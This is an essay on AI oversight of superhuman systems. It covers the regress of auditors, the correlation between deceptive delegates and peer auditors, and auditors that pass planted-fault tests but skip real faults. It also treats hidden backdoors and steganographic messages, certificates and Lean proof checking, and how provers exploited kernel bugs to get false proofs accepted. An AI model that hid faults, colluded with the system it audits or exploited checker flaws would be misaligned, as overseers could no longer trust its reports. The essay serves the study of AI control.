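# Whether AI auditors must be as capable as the superintelligence they audit

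## The dilemma and the regress of auditors

An AI auditor is an AI system that examines another AI system's work and reports the faults it finds. Developers already use AI auditors to review code, grade answers and watch software agents for misconduct. The question of how capable an auditor must be becomes pressing with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. People could not check such a system's work unaided. They might have other AI systems check it, but then they would need some reason to trust the auditors.

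A company might ask an AI system to design a processor because the system does this better than any living engineer. The company wants its engineers to check the output of this system, called the delegate. They can build the chip and time it, but they cannot follow the reasons for most of the design. They therefore cannot tell whether it has a flaw that appears only under a rare load, or a back door that the delegate added on purpose. If they reject whatever they do not understand, they lose the advantage of using the delegate, but if they accept everything, the delegate in effect decides whether its own design is used.

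More human effort may not help much. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were split into small parts and AI systems debated the considerations in front of them. Physicists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory. In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, similarly wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Their team set out to build a roughly human-level AI researcher that could study and direct other AI systems, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

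### The argument

An auditor can have less general capability than the delegate (a weaker auditor) or roughly the same (a peer auditor). Neither seems to be what people need, and the reasons fit into a short argument:

1. People cannot check the delegate's work themselves, so they rely on an auditor.
2. The auditor is either weaker than the delegate or at least its equal.
3. A weaker auditor may miss some of the delegate's faults, especially faults that the delegate hides.
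4. A peer auditor could find those faults, but it needs the very trust that the delegate lacked. People cannot check its reports either, and whatever might lead the delegate to err or deceive might also be at work in the auditor.
5. So someone must audit the peer auditor, and the same choice between a weaker auditor and a peer comes up again.

The result is a regress of auditors, a chain in which each auditor needs another auditor before people can trust it. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) ask "who audits the auditor?" as soon as they consider using a separate AI model as the auditor. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a formal version of the problem, arguing that any adequate supervisor must be as general as what it supervises.

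*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes each agent by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. On this description, even a finite chain of increasingly discerning evaluators can lack a foundation, because each step rests on an evaluator whose own adequacy nobody has established. A supervisor can show that it sees a difference its subordinate misses by giving different replies to two inputs that look identical to the subordinate. The replies show the subordinate that the supervisor distinguishes the inputs, but not that its answers about them are right. People who read a superhuman auditor's report are in the same position as the subordinate.

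But the argument has two weaknesses. The premise that a weaker auditor "may" miss faults leaves open how many it would miss and which ones. The step from "as capable as the delegate" to "as hard to trust" also assumes that trust depends only on capability. An external accountant can be as clever as the treasurer whose books they audit, and people still trust the accountant more because of who pays whom and what happens to accountants who lie. Trust in two AI systems would also depend on how their developers trained them and whether either gains anything by staying silent about the other's faults.

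### Four ways to match a delegate

An auditor can match a delegate in at least four respects, and it can fall short in one without falling short in the others.

By capability, people usually mean general capability, which is how well a system does across many kinds of task. The capability gap is how far the delegate exceeds the auditor in general capability. An audit requires a narrower skill, finding the particular fault in question, and a system can be strong in one and weak in the other. A proof checker, a small program that checks a mathematical proof step by step, has almost no general capability but will reject an invalid step from any mathematician.

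Even between two AI systems, neither may be weaker overall. Mahran counts one agent as at least as sharp as another only if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can, and expects that agents built differently will usually each catch something the other misses. In one of Mahran's toy examples, an agent reads the reasoning in a worked solution, which its evaluator ignores, but the agent mistakes every final answer of 8 for a 3, and the evaluator never does.

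Auditors also differ in the information they have. An auditor may see only the delegate's answers, or it may also see the delegate's written reasoning, internal computations and action logs. Vadlamani and colleagues sort human auditors by this kind of access. Outside researchers usually have black-box access, which means they can try inputs and look at outputs. Trusted third parties get grey-box access, with some documentation and controlled tests. A company's own teams have white-box access to the model's internals and training.

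Intelligence does not make up for missing information. Suppose a judge grades worked solutions by the final answer alone. It cannot tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer, and Mahran points out that no rubric applied only to final answers can change this, however long it is. A much less intelligent judge that reads the reasoning could catch the flaw.

More computing time can also help the auditor. A company can let one or even a hundred copies of the delegate spend far longer checking a decision than the delegate spent making it. Carlsmith lists such expensive evaluations, in which large teams of AI systems run for a long time, among the ways to strengthen oversight. But a delegate that makes thousands of changes to a program every day works too fast for a person to judge each one. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that human reviewers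 judge the decisions and contracts (statements of what each part of a program must do) while machines check the changes against them. Because the contracts are short, stable and far fewer than the changes, a reviewer who is slower and less capable than the delegate can still judge them, although a fault that no contract covers would be missed.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, made an early case that the advantage that counts is knowledge. He claimed that oversight works when the overseer is better informed than the system it oversees. An overseer who knows everything the system knows can judge an action at least as well as the system can, so the system has little to gain from trying to fool it. But an overseer can be smarter than the system and still lack what the system knows, a difficulty that researchers call the informed oversight problem.

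An auditor far smarter than the delegate it audits may still be unable to check the delegate's work. For example, a hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a string of fixed length, and nobody has a practical way to run it backwards. If someone asks the delegate for a string that comes from an input beginning with 111, the delegate can pick such an input, compute the string and hand it over. The auditor cannot tell whether the string meets the request, because it would have to recover the input. The delegate might also hide a message in a picture of a cat. If the message is hidden well enough, the auditor has to give the same score to pictures with and without one.

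The delegate can make the string easy to check by also handing over the input, which lets the auditor quickly recompute the hash. Extra material that lets a weaker party check an answer is called a certificate. The cat picture is harder to certify because the delegate would have to prove that something is absent. Watching the delegate's thinking would help the auditor, but this would require both access to that thinking and the intelligence to understand how the delegate's mind works.

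### Honest error and deception

An auditor can be good at catching honest errors, which a system did not intend and is not hiding, but bad at catching deception, in which the system knows of a fault and conceals it. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose review of an employee's code may catch any innocent bug but still miss bugs that the employee has deliberately hidden. Evidence about the employee, rather than the code, usually makes up for this. A detective judging a detailed and consistent alibi also relies on evidence about the person, since the alibi is convincing partly because the suspect probably could not have invented it. A superintelligence could have invented it, so the same alibi from it would be much weaker evidence.

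Honest errors can also be hard to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider AI agents that do research on AI safety. They assume that no agent is deliberately sabotaging the work, and still expect systematic errors that reviewers do not notice. Developers train such agents on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. For the auditor, the effect is much the same as concealment, though nobody intended it. Agents will also make errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might write a test of whether a model is scheming and save it as scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

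Auditors can fail in both ways too. They may overlook a fault, or see it and not report it. A trusted auditor is one that people have independent reason to believe will report what it finds. It may still find very little, because "trusted" describes only its willingness to report.

### How much skill is trust worth?

Suppose a trusted weaker auditor reports 30% of the real faults in the delegate's work. A peer auditor reports 90% of them if it is honest and none if it hides faults. If *h* is the chance that the peer hides faults, it reports on average a fraction 0.9 × (1 − *h*) of them, which exceeds 0.3 exactly when *h* is below two thirds. In general, if the weaker auditor reports a fraction *w* of the faults and an honest peer reports a fraction *s*, the peer reports more on average when *h* < 1 − *w*/*s*.

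Two thirds looks like a generous margin. A company that thought its peer auditor had an even chance of hiding faults would still expect to catch 45% of them with it, compared with 30% with the trusted auditor. The 30% is also a fair starting figure. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert sabotaged AI safety experiments. AI-assisted human auditors fully identified 17% of the planted faults, while the best AI auditor identified 32%.

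Deliberate faults are the ones people fear most, and they occur only when the delegate is deceiving. So the *h* in the formula should be P(A | D), the probability that the auditor hides faults (A) *given that the delegate is deceiving* (D). P(A) can be a very poor estimate of this.

Suppose people estimate a 10% chance that each system is deceptive. If the two systems are independent, P(A | D) is also 10%, and the peer auditor reports 81% of deliberate faults. But if the peer is a copy of the delegate or comes from nearly the same training, whatever made one deceptive has probably made the other deceptive too. If P(A | D) is 95%, the peer reports only 4.5% of deliberate faults, even though the overall chance that it hides faults is still 10%.

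| Auditor | Honest errors reported | Deliberate faults reported | All faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted weaker auditor | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Peer, independent of the delegate | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Peer that hides faults in 95% of the cases where the delegate deceives | 89.5% | 4.5% | 81% |

If honest and deceptive delegates produce faults equally often, as the last column assumes, the two peers have the same overall detection rate, and a company that knew only this rate could not tell them apart. If both systems have the same chance *p* of deceiving, then P(A | D) = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between the two. When *p* is 10%, the peer loses its advantage on deliberate faults once *r* passes about 0.63.

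The example makes three simplifications. First, it gives the weaker auditor the same detection rate for hidden faults as for innocent ones, when its rate for hidden faults will probably be lower. If that rate fell from 30% to 10% while the honest peer's stayed at 90%, the peer would be the better choice for any *h* below eight ninths. Second, the example ignores the false alarm rate, which is the share of faultless cases that an auditor reports as faulty. An auditor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. Third, people can run both auditors instead of choosing one. As long as they follow up every flag from the weaker, trusted auditor, adding the peer cannot lower the combined detection rate below the original example's 30%. The risk is that they will ignore a flag from the weaker auditor because the more capable one reported no fault.

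No one has directly measured P(A | D) for a superhuman delegate, but there is evidence that AI auditors tend to fail where AI delegates fail. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights, data and training processes to make the outputs of AI researchers more correlated than those of human researchers. Buying the auditor from another developer helps less than one might expect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares each of 130 language models with similarly capable models from other developers on multiple-choice tests, and reports that their mistakes grow more similar as capability rises. These are honest errors, so they bear more on the 90% in the example than on *h*. An honest peer may miss exactly the errors that the delegate tends to make.

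Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, come closer to the case of an auditor that covers for a delegate. They had language models rate actions for risk or correctness, and varied whether the action appeared as the model's own output or as something a user had submitted in a new conversation. The models were more lenient when rating actions they had just produced. With code patches, the chance that a model rated a working patch above a broken one fell from 99% to 89% when it gave the rating in the same response as the patch. In another setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions in the code. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not produce the effect, so asking for the rating in a new conversation is an easy but partial remedy. Khullar and colleagues think the bias is unlikely to have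 the same roots as deliberate collusion, but the consequence is similar for whoever relies on the auditor.

### Where a regress can stop

The regress stops if people can rely on an auditor, or a group of auditors, without needing another to check it. They might trust an auditor on grounds other than an audit, have auditors check one another, or measure an auditor's reliability on cases where they know the answer.

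Trust in an auditor can rest on ordinary grounds other than another audit. People can read a small program line by line, or they may know that an older model is unable to plan a concealment. The chain of auditors may also end with people. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that every autonomous AI system requires human judgment, but that this judgment can move from running the system to designing it, from an operator to a verifier, or into an institution's procedures. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* adds that people should keep the right to decide even where an AI agent predicts a decision's consequences better than any engineer, because the project's owners answer for the costs and risks.

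A stricter view is that humans must understand the work itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) accepts AI review as an aid, but not as a replacement for human understanding until someone proves that AI review is adequate. Human auditors would call a research project's contributors to a meeting at short notice and bar them from using AI tools to answer questions, which makes it hard to cram or cheat. This would stop the regress at a point most people would accept. However, research could go no faster than the contributors could understand it, and if no person could grasp the delegate's reasons, the contributors would fail the audit.

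Mutual checking turns the chain of auditors into a loop in which each system must expose the others' faults. Whether this works depends again on P(A | D), since systems that all keep quiet together report nothing. It also depends on what the systems can observe. Mahran proves that adding a monitor lets a group distinguish more cases only if the new monitor can distinguish two cases that all the existing monitors confuse. Ten copies of one auditor can distinguish only what one copy can, although a vote among them may average out random errors. When two auditors disagree, someone has to decide which is right, and that may be the least capable party involved.

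To measure how well an auditor finds faults, people plant known faults in some work and count how many it reports. Vadlamani and colleagues favour a statistical approach to auditing in general, partly because of the question of who audits an AI auditor. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who worked with AI auditing agents also asked how reliable the fault detector was, and whether the agent that invented attacks knew the current techniques. A drop in reported failures may mean that the audited system has improved, or only that someone has changed the detector, so the paper recommends that teams track versions of their auditing agents and retest them regularly.

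A detection rate measures how often an auditor reports the planted faults in a test, whatever its motives. The rate may not carry over to the delegate's real work, where the faults may be harder to find. Carlsmith describes gathering evidence on this by training a system on problems of difficulty one, testing it at difficulty two, and using the result to predict how it will do at difficulty three, where nobody can check the answers. He adds that this does not work on systems that scheme. An auditor that recognises the test can report every planted fault and later pass over the real ones, so a high score shows what it can find but not what it will report once nobody knows the answer.

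## Small programs that check stronger ones: proof checkers and compilers

An auditor can behave well in a test and badly afterwards only if it is clever enough to tell the two apart. A program that multiplies two numbers is far too simple to do that or to side with the delegate, yet a single multiplication is enough to audit some claims.

### Certificates

According to a well-known story, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in 1903 without saying a word. He calculated 2⁶⁷ − 1 on a blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. He later said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone in the audience could check them in minutes, without knowing how Cole had found them or whether he was honest.

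The two factors are a certificate that the number is not prime. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate too, although primality looks harder to certify because it means that no such factors exist. The prover (the party that supplies the certificate) gives a number whose powers, divided by the prime *p*, leave every remainder from 1 to *p* − 1. For example, the powers of 3, divided by 7, leave 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Dividing by a number that is not prime never leaves the full set. When *p* is large, there are too many powers to check one by one, so the prover also supplies the prime factors of *p* − 1. With these, the verifier (the party that checks) has to compute only a few powers.

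The prime factors of *p* − 1 need certificates of their own, but each is at most half the size of *p*, so the chain of certificates soon reaches 2, which needs none. A chain of auditors is not guaranteed to end, because each auditor may be as hard to check as the one before it.

### How Lean checks a proof

A weak verifier has difficulty checking a proof in a mathematics journal, because the proof leaves out most of the steps and a reader may need almost as much skill as the author to fill them in. A formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, generally by computer because there are so many steps. The program mathematicians most often use for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at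 Microsoft.

Lean treats a statement as a type, which fixes what would count as a proof of it, and treats a proof as an object of that type. Suppose a prover wants to show that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The complete formal proof, called the proof term, is a short function: `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. The part of Lean that checks proof terms is a fairly small program called the kernel. It goes through this one as follows:

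1. The function takes an input *h*, which stands for a proof of "A and B".
2. The second half of *h* is therefore a proof of B, and the first half is a proof of A.
3. The function puts the two halves together in the order B, A, which makes a proof of "B and A".
4. So the function turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". This matches the statement, and the kernel accepts it.

If the prover had written the halves in their old order, step 3 would have produced a proof of "A and B". The kernel would have found the mismatch and rejected the term.

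A longer proof needs more steps of this kind, but the kernel applies the same fixed list of rules to all of them and never has to come up with an idea. The ideas come from the prover, which may be a person, an AI system, or one of Lean's tactics (programs that search for a proof term). Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where a prover produces a certificate and a verifier checks it. Because the kernel is small and independent of the search, the search can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable. Even if the prover guesses or tries to cheat, people can rely on any proof that a correct kernel accepts.

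Provers have become far more capable than the programs that check their work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work and runs to some 500,000 lines, according to Hales. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Checking them takes computing power but no mathematical talent. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician who writes the blog Xena recounts trying to run the code at Anthropic's request and running out of memory. The check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

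By the autumn of 2026, mathematicians were using Lean to decide whether to believe results that no person had found. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). On 24 November, the company released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polytopes, many-dimensional versions of solids such as the cube. It held that the number of edges one must follow to get from any corner to any other is at most a polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and flat sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture.

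Sophie Huiberts, who works on this kind of problem, accepted the disproof without reading it. "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim," she writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* An AI system told her that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Nobody could write down its corners the way Cole could write his factors on a blackboard, let alone count the edges between them, so the certificate is a proof about the counterexample rather than a list of its corners.

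### Whether the statement is the one people meant

The kernel can check a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what people had in mind. This is the specification problem. Xena gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

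That slip would do little harm, because no correct kernel would accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* includes a theorem named "primes_are_odd", which assumes that *p* is prime and also that *p* equals 4. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem applies to no number and is trivial to prove.

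In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built a more deceptive case. The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and for every larger even number. All six kernel checks in an online service accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

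People can stop a delegate from quietly swapping the statement by writing it themselves. The Lean language reference describes a tool called comparator that works this way. A person puts the statement in a challenge file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. It then exports the proof term, runs it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge file. People only have to check that the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, expresses the theorem they meant. *Asking the Right Question (2026)* treats this smaller human job as the main attraction of formal proofs for overseeing AI.

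How long it takes to check that a formal statement means what it should depends on the theorem. A competent reader can do it in a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem. For the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, most of them produced by AI. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it, since a random mistake in such an intricate catalogue would probably have made the statement false. This is decent evidence against honest error, but much weaker evidence against a delegate that wants to pass off an easy theorem as a hard one, since it would choose a mistake that leaves the statement provable.

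A more mundane risk is that people see "checked in Lean" and assume more was checked than actually was. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For one paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the headline theorem in the Lean code was a corollary from the paper instead.

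Even when the statement is right, the kernel checks only the formal proof, not the explanation that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can repair or replace steps until the kernel accepts them. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so a person can still read one short statement correctly. But it is a reason not to trust a delegate's account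 of *why* something is true on the basis that the kernel accepted the proof.

### Proofs by questioning

Sometimes it is not obvious what a prover could offer as proof. Two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can produce the other. The renaming itself is then a certificate. But if the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover would have to show that every renaming fails, and even 20 points have more than two billion billion renamings. Proving that a cat picture contains no hidden message raised the same difficulty of showing that something is absent.

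In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a way for the verifier to settle the matter by asking questions. Suppose graph A is a path with lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and graph B is a star with lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic. One round goes like this:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret, and takes A for heads or B for tails. The coin lands heads, so it takes A.
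2. The verifier renames the points at random. Here 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 2, so the lines become 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2.
3. The verifier sends only these three lines to the prover and asks which graph they came from.
4. The prover sees that no point has three lines, so the graph cannot be the star, and answers A.
5. The verifier compares the answer with the coin.

A prover that can tell the graphs apart gets every round right. If the graphs were isomorphic, a randomly renamed copy of A would look just like a randomly renamed copy of B, so the message would contain no information about the coin and the prover could only guess, however intelligent it was. A false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and *k* rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

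The verifier could have found the difference between two four-point graphs without help. If the graphs had thousands of points, it might be unable to find the difference, but it could run the protocol just as easily because it only has to rename points and remember a coin toss. The protocol works only if the coin toss stays secret, since a delegate that could read the memory of the auditor's computer would pass every round even if its claim were false.

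Such a conversation is called an interactive proof, and computer scientists know exactly which problems it can settle. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover of unlimited power can convince a verifier whenever the answer is yes, while no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it when the answer is no. The verifier can toss coins, but its running time must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

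PSPACE includes questions such as who wins a board game with perfect play, provided the number of moves is at most polynomial in the board's size. Answering such a question alone could take the verifier longer than the age of the universe. In the interactive proof, the prover turns the question into a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values over far more inputs than the verifier could add up. The verifier asks for a simpler polynomial that describes how the sum depends on one variable, checks that it fits the claimed total, sets that variable to a random value, and repeats this for each variable. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover that lied about the total will almost certainly have to lie again about the smaller sum that remains. After the last variable, the verifier can compute the value itself and catch the lie.

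So a weak verifier can check answers that it could never find itself. The theorem also implies that no single prover can convince such a verifier of anything outside PSPACE. Debate, in which two provers argue against each other before the verifier, grew out of the same theory. In practice, the limits of real provers matter more. The prover in the theorem can compute every sum the verifier asks about, but a superhuman chess program might choose excellent moves without being able to work out who wins with perfect play, and it would then have nothing to prove. Much of what people would want from a superintelligence may be judgment of this kind, which is usually right for reasons nobody has turned into a proof.

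### What a fixed verifier must miss

A delegate might also do something safe that no verifier can certify. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that this is bound to happen. Hasan models the verifier as a fixed set of axioms and rules. It certifies a case (an input, the AI system's output and a policy) if there is a valid proof that the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a case is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million random digits has high complexity because almost any program that prints it must contain most of the digits.

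Hasan proves that for large enough *n*, the verifier can never establish that a particular case both complies and has complexity above *n*. Suppose it could for *n* = 1,000,000. Then someone could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes both facts about some case, and prints that case. The program would be short, needing a fixed number of bits for the rules and the search, plus about 20 more to write down 1,000,000. But no program shorter than a million bits can print that case. This is a contradiction unless the fixed part is itself close to a million bits long, in which case a larger *n* gives the contradiction.

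Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, but that does not follow for every policy. The theorem rules out proving both that a case complies and that it is highly complex, and the obstacle is proving the complexity, as Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s. An auditor only needs to prove compliance. Suppose the policy is that a delivery robot never goes faster than 10 kilometres an hour. A log of a million erratic speeds below the limit has very high complexity, yet a trivial program can compare each speed with the limit, and the record of those comparisons proves that the robot complied.

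The conclusion does hold for policies that no program can fully check, a limit that follows from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. One such policy is that software must never send out private data, whatever its input and however long it runs. For such a policy, any fixed verifier that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe ones.

Hasan proposes that the AI system attach a proof to each output. Strictly, this does not get round the limit, because the verifier in the theorem already takes a separate proof for each case. If the verifier's axioms allow no proof that a program is safe, the AI system cannot attach one. But the system can choose which program to submit. A company that wants a safe scheduling program needs only one good program with a proof, not a verifier that can recognise every safe one, and it can tell the system to keep looking until it finds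 one. The auditor rejects every program that arrives without a proof. Because of the limit, this includes some safe programs, which the company then cannot use, but the auditor still lets no unsafe program through.

### How much of a delegate's work can carry a certificate

Certificates work surprisingly well for some practical advice. Suppose a workshop earns £30 on a chair and £50 on a table. A chair takes one hour of sawing and one of painting, and a table takes one hour of sawing and three of painting. The workshop has 40 hours for sawing and 60 for painting. The delegate recommends 30 chairs and 10 tables, which earn £1,400, and claims that no other plan earns more. Its certificate is a pair of prices, £20 for an hour of sawing and £10 for an hour of painting. At these prices, the time for a chair costs £30 and the time for a table costs £20 + 3 × £10 = £50, exactly what each earns.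 So no plan can earn more than the value of all the available hours, which is 40 × £20 + 60 × £10 = £1,400.

The same trick works for any linear program, which is a problem of this form with any number of products and limits. An airline's delegate could certify that no crew schedule is more than a few pounds cheaper than the one it proposes, even if the auditor had no idea how to draw one up. But the two prices certify only the arithmetic, not that tables will sell for that much or that the owner should maximise earnings instead of giving the staff a shorter week.

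Larger decisions mix the two kinds of question. If a government asks whether to build a reservoir, the delegate might prove that the control software never opens two particular gates at once, and certify the cheapest building schedule for given costs. It cannot prove its forecast of rainfall in 30 years, or its view that supplying another town with water justifies flooding a valley. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) find that only domains with formal rules, such as proof checking, running programs and games, have verifiers that need few resources, never reward false claims and resist gaming by the prover. They note that nobody has found a way to formalise a claim such as "this drug target is promising". They also warn that insisting on checkable formats may exclude valid intuitions that are hard to formalise.

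Without a certificate, people tend to rely on a judge that has learned what good answers look like, and such a judge can fail badly when the delegate has many attempts. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this on small programs made of four arithmetic operations. A computer generated random candidates, and a verifier selected the one it rated highest. One verifier ran each candidate and counted how many of eight test cases it got right. The other, a learned judge, was a simple statistical model that scored candidates only by which operations appeared and in what order. With a single candidate, the average share of correct results was about 8% for both. With 2,048 candidates, the verifier that ran the programs reached 83%. The learned judge did best at around 512 candidates and fell to 10% at 2,048, because the larger pool contained more wrong programs that it happened to rate highly.

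This judge was deliberately crude, and in a much larger set of programs there was a plateau instead of a decline. But a weak language model judging real code also lost accuracy as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger one held up better. Choosing the judge's favourite from honest attempts was enough to produce large overestimates. When Reddy M and Karmakar had a language model try to talk the judge into higher scores, it failed. A delegate that drafts a thousand policy proposals and submits the one its auditor likes best would apply the same pressure, even with good intentions.

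Reddy M and Karmakar suggest making AI systems turn their reasoning into predictions and rewarding them when the predictions come true. This could work well for next month's rainfall, but for a reservoir that will stand for a century, the outcome comes too late, and a good record on short forecasts is only indirect evidence about long ones. Goals raise a different problem. *Asking the Right Question* says that wanting "isn't obviously a thing you can outsource," and no later event settles what people ought to have wanted.

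### Errors in the checker itself

Even when a certificate exists, people rely on the program that checks it. The trusted base of a Lean proof includes the kernel, the compiler that built it, the computer it runs on and the consistency of the underlying logic. In 2026 several people, with help from AI systems, showed that parts of this base were weaker than most users had thought.

Patrick Hulin found an error in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for a correction released on 22 July (Lean, 2026). A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the error to get a proof of "False" accepted, and every other statement follows from "False". Comparator was not affected because it runs the kernel separately.

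Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that did pass comparator. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a certain kind of nested definition. If the definition had an unused parameter, the kernel dropped the parameter before checking it, so a prover could put nonsense there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of "False", and the developers had a fix an hour after his report.

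The false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel that people run to catch errors in the official one. Nanoda did check the part of the proof that the official kernel failed to check, but a version from a week earlier had an unrelated error, and the nonsense in the proof took the one form that this version would accept. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's error. De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps, since it took two distinct errors to get the proof through.

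That is right, but it helps less against a capable prover than against accidental faults. If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, an accidental fault would pass both only once in a million. Those odds don't apply to a prover that is deliberately looking for errors. It needs to find one in each kernel and write a single proof that exploits both, which Kumar's proof shows is possible. More hopefully, the errors can run out. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which OpenAI lent to Lean's developers, soon found several more in the official kernel. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda would have caught every one.

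Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company Trail of Bits made Lean show blue check marks beside a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel's logic was sound, but a function that cuts pieces out of text had a bug, which Trail of Bits describes in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

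By October the developers had gone further and verified a proof checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a model within set theory. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel without any loss of speed. Con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

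The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This apparent circularity is less worrying than it sounds, because an undiscovered error in the official kernel would undermine con-leche only if this particular proof exploited it, either by accident or because Claude had put the exploit there. The proof must also assume that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind will always remain, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, but nearly all of modern mathematics relies on this one.

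Proof and logic don't protect con-leche from the compiler, which might turn a correct program into a faulty one. A bit in the computer's memory might also flip during a check, but repeating the check on another machine makes such an error unlikely to go unnoticed. A compiler deliberately designed to insert faults is a harder problem that has been known for a long time.

### Thompson's attack

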